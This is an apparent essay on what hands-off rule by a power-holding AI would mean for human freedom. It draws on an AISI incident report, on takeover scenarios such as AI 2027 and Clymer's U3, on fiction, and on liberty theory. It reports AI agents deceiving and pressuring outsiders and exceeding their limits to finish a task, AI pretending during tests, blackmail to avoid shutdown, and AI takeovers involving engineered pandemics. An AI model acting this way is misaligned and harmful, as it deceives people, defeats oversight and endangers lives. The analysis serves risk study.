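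The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported a more serious case in August 2026. It had run a security challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. In the worst incident, an agent deceived an outsider and pressured him to approve something harmful. He refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

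Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs. AISI had switched off some of the usual safety filters and deliberately allowed internet access, and it had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its intended limits, but agents also crossed those limits in runs with correct instructions.

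AISI concluded that the agents acted as they did to complete their task. Nothing in its account suggests that they wanted to hurt anyone or gain power over people. Their behavior resembles the danger from an indifferent AI, though AISI could not tell how fully the agents understood that the people were real.

The agents were also in a very different position from an AI with secured power. They may have thought they would fail completely if they left outsiders alone, while a ruling AI might give up only a billionth of its resources by leaving humans alone. An agent that would deceive a stranger to avoid failure might still refuse to do so for such a small gain.

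### The King Lear problem

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses King Lear to explain why it is hard to test an AI that might one day rule. In Shakespeare's play, Lear gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him, and finds out what they really think of him once they no longer need his favour. Similarly, people can watch how an AI behaves while they can still correct it, but that may not show how it would treat them once it no longer needed anyone's approval.

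Suppose testers think an AI is equally likely to be sincere or to be pretending. Suppose also that a sincere AI passes each test 99.9% of the time and a pretender passes 99% of the time. If the AI passes 100 tests in a row, the chance that it is sincere rises from 50% to about 71%. But if a pretender is careful enough to pass as often as a sincere AI, the chance stays at 50% however many tests the AI passes.

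Present models may not be capable of pretending so well. They misbehave fairly often in tests, and some write out their plans to deceive people in text that researchers can read. This makes their behaviour easier to take at face value, but also makes them less like an AI that could take over. A more capable AI might hide its intentions better and notice more often when it is being tested.

Bad behaviour in tests also may not predict how an AI would act once it had secured power. The models in the blackmail test faced shutdown, which such an AI would not. Some of them might treat people better once nobody could threaten them. An AI that had lied only to avoid retraining would have less reason to lie, but also less reason to be considerate.

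Nobody can safely give an AI real power over humanity to see what it does. Testers could instead try to make a model believe that it already ruled the world, but if it detected the pretence, they would learn only how it behaved in a test. Uuk and colleagues warn that responsible researchers may never be able to make tests realistic enough for the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

Researchers could instead look inside a model for signs of what it values. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple program to predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. But they trained the program on the models' own answers, so if a model was hiding its preferences, the program might only learn to predict its insincere answers.

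## What would life under such an AI be like?

Every full description of life under an AI that has secured power is invented, some by researchers and some by novelists. Few of these writers set out to draft a complete set of laws. Readers can compare their worlds by asking six questions about each: where people may live, whether they may have children, what they may research, whether they may organise, whether they know who rules them, and whether they can appeal against a decision.

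In the first few worlds, developers succeeded in building an AI that cares about people. These worlds give us some idea of what even a kind ruler might have to forbid, but we learn less from them about a misaligned AI, which might not want to be kind.

### A kind ruler with few laws

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a benevolent superintelligence that would run the solar system much as an operating system runs a computer. Yudkowsky called this the Sysop Scenario (short for "system operator"). People could do anything they liked with their own matter except use it against someone else. If a man tried to turn some of his into a laser aimed at your house, the Sysop would refuse and return an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he wanted to show that an all-powerful AI need not meddle in people's lives.

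Everyone alive would choose between uploading and staying on Earth. Those who uploaded would have a computer run their mind in place of their brain, and would receive an equal share of the solar system. Those who stayed could do so for good or just while they thought it over. There were about six billion people at the time, so each share would have had about a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, though nearly all of it would have been gas in the Sun. Yudkowsky thought it fair to leave Earth to those who stayed if their fraction of humanity was at least Earth's fraction of the solar system's mass. That is about three millionths, so 18,000 people would have been enough.

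Uploaded people could copy themselves almost instantly, so the Sysop might have to limit how many new people they created. If one person and all their copies doubled every second, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 seconds. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone creating a new person should have to give that person a minimum amount of matter, energy and computing power, perhaps enough to live on until the end of the universe. He added that the rule might be unnecessary if computing power grew faster than anyone could copy themselves. He did not say whether it would apply to ordinary births on Earth.

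The ban on harming others would also restrict research, because people could create new minds in order to hurt them. The Sysop would stop anyone from using a home computer to build an AI they could torment. To do that, it would have to know what every program on every computer was doing. Yudkowsky hoped that its presence on Earth would be "utterly unobtrusive", but that could only mean people wouldn't notice the inspections.

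People could organise as they liked and live in communities with their own rules, as long as nobody coerced anyone. Yudkowsky wanted a single ruler over all these communities because he saw two dangers in each having its own superintelligence. If weapons were stronger than defences, one aggressive AI could destroy everybody else. He compared adding more AIs to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each new AI had a one-in-52 chance of being an aggressor, there would be an 86% chance of at least one among the first hundred. If defences were stronger, a cruel AI could torture trillions of people and nobody could get past its defences to rescue them.

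A self-preserving AI would accept the first argument whatever its values, since an aggressive rival would threaten it too. Only an AI that cared about the victims would have a reason to accept the second.

People would know about the Sysop, because it would have asked them where they wanted to live, but they would have no court where they could challenge it. The AI would also decide whether to have a Sysop at all. Yudkowsky wrote that a friendly AI would allow several independent civilisations instead if the people who hated living under a Sysop would be more frustrated than the victims it protected. Complaints could change the outcome, but the AI alone would decide how much weight to give them.

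Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, imagined a ruler that did even less. It would set up a world that worked by better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish when nobody needed it. He said he preferred this because his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. But he said he could not build this preference into an AI, because its values should come from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

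Robin Hanson replied that even such an abstract goal would be the builders' own choice, and that many people would see an attempt to put them under such an AI as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who cuts a pie into fair shares is not on the same moral level as someone who grabs the whole pie, even if both act on their own values. That is a good reply to the charge of selfishness, but it doesn't address Hanson's other complaint, that most people would have had no say in who chose the AI's goal.

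Of the scenarios in which the AI treats people well, the one where it vanishes is the hardest to reconcile with an AI that wants to keep existing. Such an AI would have no reason to vanish, and if it did, people could go back to building rivals unless its rules were somehow enforced without it.

### A ruler that hides

The "Protector God" is another of the twelve futures from Tegmark's book that Conn summarises. This AI knows and can do almost everything, and it tries to make people as happy as possible. It intervenes only in ways that leave them feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. In another of these futures, the "Benevolent Dictator", everyone knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve.

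People under the Protector God would probably answer the six questions much as we would today. They would think parliaments made the laws and courts heard appeals. But a scientist who came close to building a rival AI might lose her funding or find that a fault had wiped her data, and she would assume it was bad luck. If the AI stopped a thousand people a day like this, it would happen to the average person about once every 22,000 years, so hardly anyone would see a pattern. The scientist couldn't appeal, because she wouldn't know that anyone had made a decision about her. If she guessed the truth and campaigned against it, most people would think she was a crank.

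Hiding would also suit a self-preserving AI that didn't care about people's happiness, since people are unlikely to rebel against a ruler they don't believe exists. But a hidden AI could not tell people what it had forbidden, so it would have to prevent every violation itself, whereas an open ruler could rely on most people to obey. It would also have to hide its industrial expansion, and astronomers would soon notice if it started dismantling Mercury. A hidden ruler is therefore more plausible if the AI needs few resources or can build far away.

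### What a good future would require

The economist Jakub Growiec argued in January 2026 that a future under superintelligence could be good for us only if the AI pursued humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Yudkowsky introduced the phrase in 2004 to mean, roughly, what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Growiec believes that humanity probably has such a common will, but that nobody can fully work it out, partly because we don't know what future technology will make possible. The AI would have to keep improving its understanding of what we want, and never drift towards increasing its own control at our expense.

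On this view, no fixed list of permissions could be right forever. Growiec notes that until roughly the nineteenth or twentieth century, people's desire to control their surroundings led them to have as many children as possible. Later it led them to have fewer children and educate them better. An AI that fixed its family policy in 1700 would have kept pushing people to have more children long after most of them had stopped wanting to.

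Growiec has a firmer view about who should rule. He thinks people generally try to control as much of their surroundings as they can, by surviving, gathering resources, using them efficiently and finding new ways to do all three. He therefore expects our common will to include humanity controlling its own future. He also suspects, but says he can't prove, that it includes refusing to accept the loss of that control. If so, even a bloodless takeover by a well-meaning AI could make people miserable.

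This makes his requirement almost impossible to meet. The AI would have to hold all the power on behalf of people who didn't want it to, unless it gave the power back, as Yudkowsky described in 2008. Growiec says he can't imagine any concrete path to a good outcome.

He may be too pessimistic about what people would accept. Much of his evidence comes from a world in which people, companies and states compete, and those who fall behind can lose everything. People who seek power to protect themselves might want less of it if nobody could hurt them. Many of us also happily hand over control to surgeons and airline pilots, although we can usually choose the surgeon, and the pilot's control ends when the plane lands.

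### One commandment

The Eschaton, from Charles Stross's novels *Singularity Sky* (2003) and *Iron Sunrise* (2004), is a superintelligence that mostly wants to go on existing. According to a review in the magazine Strange Horizons, it instantly moves nine-tenths of humanity off Earth, scatters them across thousands of light years and into the past, and then leaves them to develop as they like. On each world, the settlers find a monument with a message from the Eschaton, which a review on the website Fourmilab quotes. In it, the Eschaton says it is not their god, is descended from them and exists in their future. It then gives a single order, "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone", followed by "Or else."

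The Eschaton's one law forbids violating causality, which here means using time travel to interfere with the past. It applies to every place and time from which a change could reach the Eschaton. The law protects the Eschaton's own life, since anyone who broke it could change history so that the Eschaton never existed.

The Eschaton leaves everything else up to the people it has moved. They can live where they like, have as many children as they want, research anything except time travel and set up any kind of government. Earth splits into about 15,000 small political communities. One group of colonies, the New Republic, limits its people to late-nineteenth-century technology and has a secret police, and the Eschaton doesn't interfere. The Sysop would have stopped the secret police from hurting anyone, but the Eschaton has no reason to, since the police pose no danger to it.

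Everyone knows that the Eschaton made the law and what the law forbids, but nobody can appeal, and it punishes whole worlds. It may hit a planet with an object travelling at nearly the speed of light, or make the planet's star explode, so a family could die because of an experiment in a laboratory they had never heard of.

An AI that left people unwatched might need such punishments. Someone tempted to break a rule will compare the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a ruler catches only one offender in a hundred, it has to threaten each with a loss more than a hundred times as large as the gain. The Sysop sees and blocks every attempt, so it needs no punishments. An AI that wanted to give people more privacy without accepting more risk would have to threaten harsher punishments.

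It could also act quietly, as the Eschaton sometimes does. In *Singularity Sky*, the New Republic plans to send a battle fleet back in time. An engineer secretly working for the Eschaton puts a 16-microsecond error into the software that controls the flagship's engines, and the fleet arrives slightly too late for its plan to work.

Of the rulers discussed here, the Eschaton comes closest to an AI that cares mainly about itself and leaves humans alone. But Stross gave it only one law for the sake of the story. He wanted scattered human colonies and ships that could travel faster than light. In physics, faster-than-light travel would also make time travel possible, so he needed something to stop his characters from using it. A real AI would probably worry much more about a rival AI than about time travel. Like the Gatekeeper, it would need rules about chips and research, which affect ordinary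 life much more than a ban on time machines.

An AI might also do something drastic to people before leaving them alone. In Stross's novels, Earth had more than ten billion inhabitants, so the Eschaton moved about nine billion of them without asking. A real AI that wanted Earth for its factories could also move us, if it had somewhere else to put us, and then never interfere with us again.

### Kept, enclosed or replaced

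In Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario, another of his possible futures, an AI keeps some humans alive, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Conn doesn't list the AI's rules, but real zoos suggest what they might be. Keepers decide where each animal lives. They also control breeding, because space is limited and small populations risk inbreeding. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe because his genes were already common in the breeding programme. An AI that wanted to preserve humans as a species might treat surplus people the same way, even if it gave the rest plenty of food and good medical care.

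*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) tells a story with a similar ending, in which an AI called U3 confines the few surviving humans to managed environments. U3 first uses faked intelligence to start a war between major powers, then releases engineered diseases that bring down societies everywhere. Hidden factories and human collaborators help it outpace the remaining governments.

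Enclosing people would make them easy to guard. In Clymer's story, it might also be the only way to keep them alive. Some of U3's weapons are "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life. Biologists fear that our immune systems would fail to recognise such microbes, and if they had spread through soil and water, people might not be able to live outdoors. The survivors would then depend on the AI for clean air as well as food. They could hardly plot against it, since damaging the machines confining them might also let the microbes in.

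*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a world that looks much better for a while. The scenario, presented as one of many possible futures, has two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company and its government press ahead with a misaligned AI, and humans probably lose their last chance to control their future at the end of 2027. By late 2029 an AI called Consensus-1 is in charge, with no rival because it is a compromise between the leading American and Chinese AIs.

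Life at that point is comfortable. Most diseases are curable, poverty has ended, and almost everyone receives a luxurious income without having to work. People can live wherever robots and factories haven't filled the land, and nothing in the story stops them from having children. Leaders only appear to lead. Anyone who is still unhappy can post angry messages, but the AI controls politics and the media so thoroughly that protest changes nothing. Everyone knows that the AI could overpower them, but most believe it is on their side, and they trust it more with each week that passes without an attack.

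In 2030 the robots run out of room. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that people are too much in the way. It secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases and triggers them all at once, and most people die within hours. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

People in this story live well for about two and a half years after losing any real chance to stop the AI. Someone who asked the six questions in 2029 would have gotten mostly encouraging answers, because the questions cover what a ruler allows now, not how long it will keep allowing it. Consensus-1 held back only because waiting made its success more certain. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that it cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about the preferences of insects. An AI that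 cared even slightly, in the right way, might have kept building around people or moved its factories into space sooner.

The AI does keep something like humans. By 2035 its laboratories and data centres cover the Earth, and some house bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like rooms all day, reading about the AI's progress and excitedly approving of everything. This satisfies some of the drives that an earlier AI acquired in training and passed on. If asked the six questions, these creatures would presumably be delighted with every answer. Their happiness wouldn't show how the AI had treated humans, because it designed them to be pleased.

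### A stronger power that keeps away

People who hope that a superintelligence would leave us alone sometimes point to North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean. The Sentinelese, who live there, probably number between 50 and 200. They hunt, fish and gather, and have killed outsiders who came ashore. The Indian government could easily take the island, but it forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) and patrols the surrounding waters.

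The government adopted this policy after outsiders had done great harm in the region. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, carried off an elderly couple and four children from the island. The couple soon fell ill and died, and he sent the children back with presents. The Great Andamanese, who lived on nearby islands, numbered several thousand when the British founded a prison colony there in 1858. Disease and violence later reduced them to a few dozen.

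A 1956 regulation closed tribal areas to outsiders, but from 1967 the government sent its own expeditions to North Sentinel with coconuts and other gifts. In 1991 some islanders came out unarmed and took coconuts from the visitors' hands. Officials ended the visits a few years later, partly for fear of spreading disease. When islanders killed an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018, the police arrested the fishermen who had taken him there and left the islanders alone.

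The exclusion zone restricts only outsiders, so the people it protects raise their children, settle their disputes and make their tools as they like. An AI could copy this by writing rules that keep its own factories and robots away from Earth.

But the Sentinelese have no part in deciding the policy, and may not know that a country called India claims their island. Officials in New Delhi and the local administration decide how far away others must stay. In August 2018, three months before Chau's death, the government dropped one of the permits that foreigners needed for 29 islands, including North Sentinel, though other rules still barred them from landing there. Activists and lawyers can challenge such decisions on the islanders' behalf, but if a single AI ruled everyone, no outsiders could do the same for us.

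North Sentinel covers about 60 square kilometres, or one part in 55,000 of India. That is a far larger share than a patient AI would lose by keeping Earth livable. But the Indian government has never had much use for the island. It did want a road through the forest of the Jarawa, another people of the Andaman Islands, and built one. In 2002 India's Supreme Court ordered the closure of the stretch beside and through the Jarawa's reserve, but traffic continued. An AI that wanted Earth's surface for industrial expansion would be more like the government when it built that road.

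The Sentinelese also can't threaten India. Their arrows don't reach far beyond the beach, so patrols can stay out at sea and India doesn't need to know what they do in the forest. Humans could build a rival AI, so a ruling AI would have reason to watch us much more closely.

Indian officials also have reasons for restraint toward the Sentinelese that an AI might not have toward us. They belong to the same species as the islanders, know what it is to lose a parent or a child, and answer to voters and judges, some of whom care about the islanders' rights. The comparison is therefore most useful for thinking about an AI that already cares about people's wishes, and it gives little reason to expect restraint from an indifferent one.

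Some people who care about the Sentinelese think leaving them alone is wrong, because they have no modern medicine and might be glad to have it. Nobody has been able to explain to them what they are missing. Under the Sysop, people who stayed on Earth would at least have heard the offer and turned it down.

The table sets the worlds side by side, with a dash where the answer is unclear.

| World | Kind AI assumed? | Where people live | Children | Research | Organising | Know who rules? | Appeal |
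|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Yes | Earth or a share of the solar system | Uploads may have to provide for them | Nothing that harms a mind | Yes, without coercion | Yes | The AI weighs complaints |
| Protector God | Yes | – | – | – | Seems free | Many doubt it | None |
| Eschaton | No | Anywhere, after a forced move | Yes | All but time travel | Yes | Yes | None |
| Zookeeper | No | Where the AI keeps them | Probably rationed | – | – | Yes | – |
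| U3's survivors | No | Managed environments | – | – | – | – | – |
| Consensus-1 in 2029 | No | Outside the robot zones | Yes | – | Protest has no effect | Most misjudge it | None |
| North Sentinel | Does not apply | Their island | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Only through outsiders |

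## Would people left alone on these terms be free, and for how long?

The Sentinelese run their own lives, but officials in New Delhi decide the future of their island. Under hands-off rule by an AI, everyone would be in a similar position. The AI would forbid a few things, such as building a rival AI, and could forbid more whenever it liked. Political philosophers disagree about whether people are free when someone could interfere with them at will but never does.

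### Being let alone

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described one kind of freedom as the area within which a person can act without other people getting in the way. Philosophers call this freedom as non-interference. Berlin separated how much a government interferes with people from who governs them, so a despot could leave his subjects a good deal of this freedom. Berlin thought unconventional people might have had an easier time in Frederick the Great's Prussia than in many democracies.

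By Berlin's standard, people under hands-off rule would be free to marry, worship, trade and argue as they liked, but not to build large data centres, do some kinds of research or perhaps settle in space. Many people might have more freedom than they do now, but only if the AI also restrained human governments. Berlin counted interference by anyone as a loss of freedom, so a political prisoner would be no freer under an AI that ignored human affairs.

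Pettit considers being "let alone" an impoverished idea of freedom, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Faculty Book*. He gives the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes but could do so at any moment and for any reason. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree, because freedom requires the absence of domination. He also thinks people need a social safety net to avoid depending on others, and an AI that merely left people alone wouldn't provide one.

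Pettit accepts interference when the person subject to it controls it. Someone who wants to drink less might give a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tell him to return it only with a day's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over at once, he interferes without dominating, because he follows instructions that the drinker gave and can withdraw. A ban on rival AI could work the same way if people had chosen it and could lift it. But an AI that had secured power would keep the ban whatever they chose. On Pettit's account, its subjects would be unfree even in choosing whom to marry, since they could choose only because the AI let them.

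### The gentle giant

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject this conclusion. Kramer imagines a giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than all his neighbours. He could rule them, but he prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer says they lose almost no freedom by living near him if there is almost no chance that he will ever interfere with them. An AI that had everything it wanted would be much like this giant, except that it would keep inspecting chip factories.

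On Carter and Kramer's view, as Moen summarises it, you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains that, for them, how free people are overall also depends partly on how likely they are to suffer interference later. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that the AI will ban an activity, someone who wants to spend 50 years on it has a 95% chance of finishing undisturbed. In a democracy with a 1% chance each year that voters will ban it, the chance is only about 60%. Carter and Kramer would consider the AI's subject freer in this respect, while Pettit would consider the voter freer, provided she has a fair share of control over the decision.

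Both sides count some interference that never happens as a loss of freedom. Carter and Shnayderman cite the philosopher Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to railway lines, where a locked switch closes a line even if no train is heading for it. Similarly, if the AI would stop anyone who tried to build a rival, everyone is unfree to build one, including people who never try. Carter and Kramer judge a person's freedom by what would happen if that person chose differently, while Pettit also considers what would happen if the ruler chose differently, even if the ruler almost certainly won't.

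Pettit bases his answer to them on a point that Berlin made. If freedom meant being able to do whatever you want, a prisoner could become free by learning to want to stay in his cell. Berlin avoided this by saying that a door must be open whether or not you want to go through it. In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit imagines that the prisoner instead charms his jailer into unlocking the door. Interference is now less likely, but the prisoner can leave only while the jailer likes him. Pettit argues that if prisoners can't free themselves by changing their own wishes, they can't do it by winning over the jailer either, so the door must be open whatever the jailer wants.

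Pettit's answer is a good one when people have to please the ruler. If they kept the AI friendly by never criticising it, they would be like the charming prisoner. Carter and Kramer could agree that these people had lost some freedom, because they could no longer both criticise the AI and live in peace. But Pettit's answer is less convincing about the giant, whose neighbours don't have to do anything to keep him in the hills.

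The philosopher Gerald Gaus describes a former Soviet general who secretly still controls a nuclear missile. Everyone is less safe because of him, but it seems odd to say that he dominates them all. An AI that had secured power would be a more plausible case of domination because it could destroy a city, as the general could, and, unlike the general, could also decide what the residents read or whom they married.

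Carter and Kramer's view also has the uncomfortable consequence that people under such an AI couldn't easily tell how free they were, because they couldn't easily find out how likely it was to interfere. In *AI 2027*, people live in luxury until the AI kills them. By Carter and Kramer's measure, these people have much less freedom than they think, because the AI is always likely to stop everything they are doing.

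### Wanting only what is allowed

People might stop wanting whatever the AI forbade. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls wishes that change in this way adaptive preferences.

People's contentment under the AI would be poor evidence that they were free. Suppose a woman could live her life in 100 different ways, and the AI forbids 10 of them. She wants to try 20 of the 100, including five of the forbidden ones, so the AI frustrates a quarter of her wishes. If she stops wanting those five, it frustrates none of her wishes. But only 90 ways of life are still open to her, so by Berlin's standard she is no freer than before. Counting ways of life is a crude measure, since some matter far more than others.

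This could happen without any manipulation. Children who grew up centuries after the last private laboratory closed might be no more interested in doing AI research than most people now are in sailing a warship. The AI could also steer people towards such habits of mind, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, and that would be interference even if nobody noticed.

Elster suggests testing whether a preference is adaptive by seeing if it reverses once the missing option becomes available. A villager who says she never wanted to live in the city may change her mind when a road opens. But an AI worried about its own safety would never make rival AI available, so nobody could run this test on the ban on rival AI, the one that mattered most. If the AI cared whether its other bans had shaped people's wishes, it could safely lift them for a while and see whether those wishes changed.

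### Could an AI stay the same for millions of years?

Even people content with their ruler would want to know how long its restraint would last. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a powerful institution run by artificial general intelligence could lock in its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

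It would first have to store its goals without errors. Suppose it keeps three copies of every bit of data, and each copy has an independent chance e of changing by accident between one check and the next. If it goes by the majority at each check, it makes a mistake only when at least two copies have changed, which has a probability of

3e² − 2e³.

If e is one in a million, the chance of a mistake is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it falls to about one in a hundred thousand trillion. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also need to keep copies in many places.

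Keeping the goals intact as the AI learns is harder. People seem to store their values in a tangle of habits and intuitions, so new experiences can change those values, and AI may be similar. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that before any important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the AI with its original values and consult it. It could also brief several copies differently and have them discuss the decision. In an extreme case, the institution could forbid any reasoning that might change the AI's values, including most philosophy, or even halt technological progress.

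The institution would also have to survive outside threats. Most natural disasters big enough to threaten civilisation would do so by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for a few years, and an AI with other sources of energy could wait for it to clear. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution might need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building an institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle uninhabited parts of space. A self-preserving AI might impose nearly the same bans under hands-off rule, so it could plausibly keep its power for a very long time without controlling much else.

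Past rulers lost power for reasons that might not apply to an AI. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Rulers also die, soldiers switch sides, and inventions such as the printing press spread new ideas. It is unclear how much ageing has mattered. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

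They claim only that lock-in is possible, not that it will happen. They are more confident that an AI could store its goals and defend itself than that it could prevent every change in its values. Aliens could also end its rule. Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls it one of the weakest points of his argument.

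The argument also assumes that someone can reliably give an AI the goals they choose, which developers can't yet do. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep its goals would have to solve this problem for its successors. It might manage that better than we can, but it would preserve whatever goals its training happened to give it.

### Locking in restraint

An AI could preserve a kind goal in the same way as a cruel one. Finnveden and colleagues mention that a libertarian group might want very long-lasting limits on interference with individuals. If a ruler left people alone, they would have good reason to want its values to stay fixed, but under a cruel ruler they could only hope that those values would change.

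But locked-in goals wouldn't guarantee that an AI kept behaving the same way. An AI that left people alone because it cared about their wishes would keep doing so for as long as it easily could. One that left them alone only because hunting them down was too much trouble might kill them all once it had better robots, without any change in its goals. Similarly, an AI that kept its promises only because it feared for its reputation might break them once it no longer had that fear.

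If an AI's restraint were permanent, any flaws in it would be permanent too. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It might make people live the same "best" day over and over. They don't expect this to happen, but a ruler that wanted to leave people alone could make a similar mistake. If its idea of interference didn't include noise, it might run deafening factories beside a town for a million years and still believe it was leaving people alone.

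Lock-in would widen Carter and Kramer's disagreement with Pettit. If the AI could never come to want to interfere with people's marriages, the chance of interference would be close to zero, and Carter and Kramer would count people as almost completely free in that part of their lives. Pettit could reply that the AI would still be their master, even if it was kind and could never change, because they would have no control over it.

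*AGI and Lock-in* also describes arrangements that might satisfy Pettit better. An institution could be designed so that only certain people's decisions, such as a democratic vote, could change it. The AI could permanently protect people's right to change most of its rules. It probably wouldn't let them vote on the ban on rival AI, but it might let them decide how much private computing to allow within a safe limit, or which inspectors could enter their homes.

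### How restraint could wear away

A growing population could make people harder to tolerate. Suppose their number grew by 1% a year and each person kept using as much energy as the average person does now. They would need as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth after about 930 years, and the Sun's entire output after about 3,100. Even a very kind AI would have to stop this growth at some point if it were willing to give up only a billionth of its resources.

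If people stayed on Earth, their waste heat would limit their growth long before then, and they could never take more than Earth's tiny share of the sunlight. If the AI let them settle elsewhere, it would lose much more and have more people to guard, which gives it further reason to keep them on Earth.

This may never become a problem, because the United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then slowly fall. Meanwhile, the AI's own resources would be growing, so it would give up a shrinking fraction of them by leaving Earth alone. An AI with a strong motive to expand is therefore most dangerous to people in its early years, while most of its industry is still on or near Earth.

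An AI might also respect the people now alive but not care whether anyone came after them. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt does not count an AI as killing people if it lets them live a normal lifespan but doesn't let civilisation continue afterwards. Such an AI could prevent all births and wait about a century for the last person to die. An AI that cared only about keeping people alive might do this, but one that cared about their wishes wouldn't, because many people want children.

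The AI could also change its mind about people as it thought more about its goals, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. A commenter on Soares's post accepts that an AI might care about "something about humans" but thinks that as the AI got better at achieving this, the results would stop matching what we want. For example, an AI that liked hearing human laughter might protect people at first, but later find that making recordings took far fewer resources.

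Another commenter is more hopeful and thinks an AI shaped by human culture could easily learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. It wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid trampling on those already here. If it designed a more powerful successor, it would make sure the successor respected those boundaries too, just as a person with principles wouldn't want to build a machine that ignored them. This is plausible if the AI has such principles, but training might instead teach it only to sound as if it did.

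Even a small chance of a change for the worse would add up. If the AI had a 0.1% chance each century of deciding to kill everyone, people would have about a one-in-22,000 chance of surviving for a million years. A later change for the better wouldn't help people who were already dead. To protect people for that long, the AI would have to make such changes less and less likely over time. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could do this gradually, by first making itself stable for a few decades and then using that time to work on staying stable for the next few centuries.

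The AI's industry could expand into the land people live on even if its values never changed. If its factories covered 0.1% of Earth's land and doubled in area every year, they would cover about half of the land after nine years and all of it a year later. For most of that time, people might see little reason to worry. The AI could also take land in small steps. If it took 1% of what people had left each time, they would have about half their land after 70 steps and a tenth after 230. An AI that weighed the loss to people against its own gain separately at each step might approve every one, even if it would never have agreed to take nine-tenths of the land at once. An AI that treated people's territory as a boundary would refuse to take even the first 1%.

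Eventually, people would die if the AI only left them alone. In a few billion years, the expansion of the Sun will make life on Earth impossible. If the AI still forbade people to leave, it would have to move them elsewhere itself or let them die.

### If everyone lived but lost the stars

Soares thinks the outcome would be terrible even if the AI kept people alive and never harmed them. He writes that he mostly focuses on making the future of the physical universe wonderful, so he has spent little time on whether survivors might end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. In their supplement, he and Yudkowsky call it a "cosmic-scale tragedy" for humanity to live in a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars with life.

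The size of the universe explains much of this view. Suppose the value of a future is proportional to the energy that people can put to good use. If having every reachable galaxy is worth 1, then extinction is worth 0 and keeping only the sunlight that reaches Earth is worth about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. On this scale, it makes almost no difference whether the AI kills everyone or leaves them Earth.

But Earth alone could support an enormous number of lives. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote Bostrom's conservative estimate that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, which assumes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years. An AI that left Earth to humans for that long would allow more than a million times as many lives as there are people today. Someone who thinks value stops growing in proportion to energy might think those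 lives are most of what matters.

Replying to Soares, a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that most people care far more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If they would probably survive, he said, telling them that they will almost certainly die could frighten them into supporting a cause they care less about. He compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone.

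Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, because he does expect people to die. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that it would be stuck in the solar system with primitive technology, but he considered that outcome unlikely. The commenter answered that people who kept a small share of resources needn't face either limit, since the AI could let them travel and use advanced technology while giving up little itself. They might use little energy, but an AI worried about rivals would have other reasons to restrict their travel and technology.

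Soares also doubted that most people care mainly about having pleasant lives for themselves and their families. Many say they do when asked, he wrote, but he guessed that they would realise they were mistaken if they thought about it more. Schubert and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect evidence. They asked British participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Among those who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst, only 23% thought that going from 80% dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% dead, so most seemed to care mainly about the immediate deaths.

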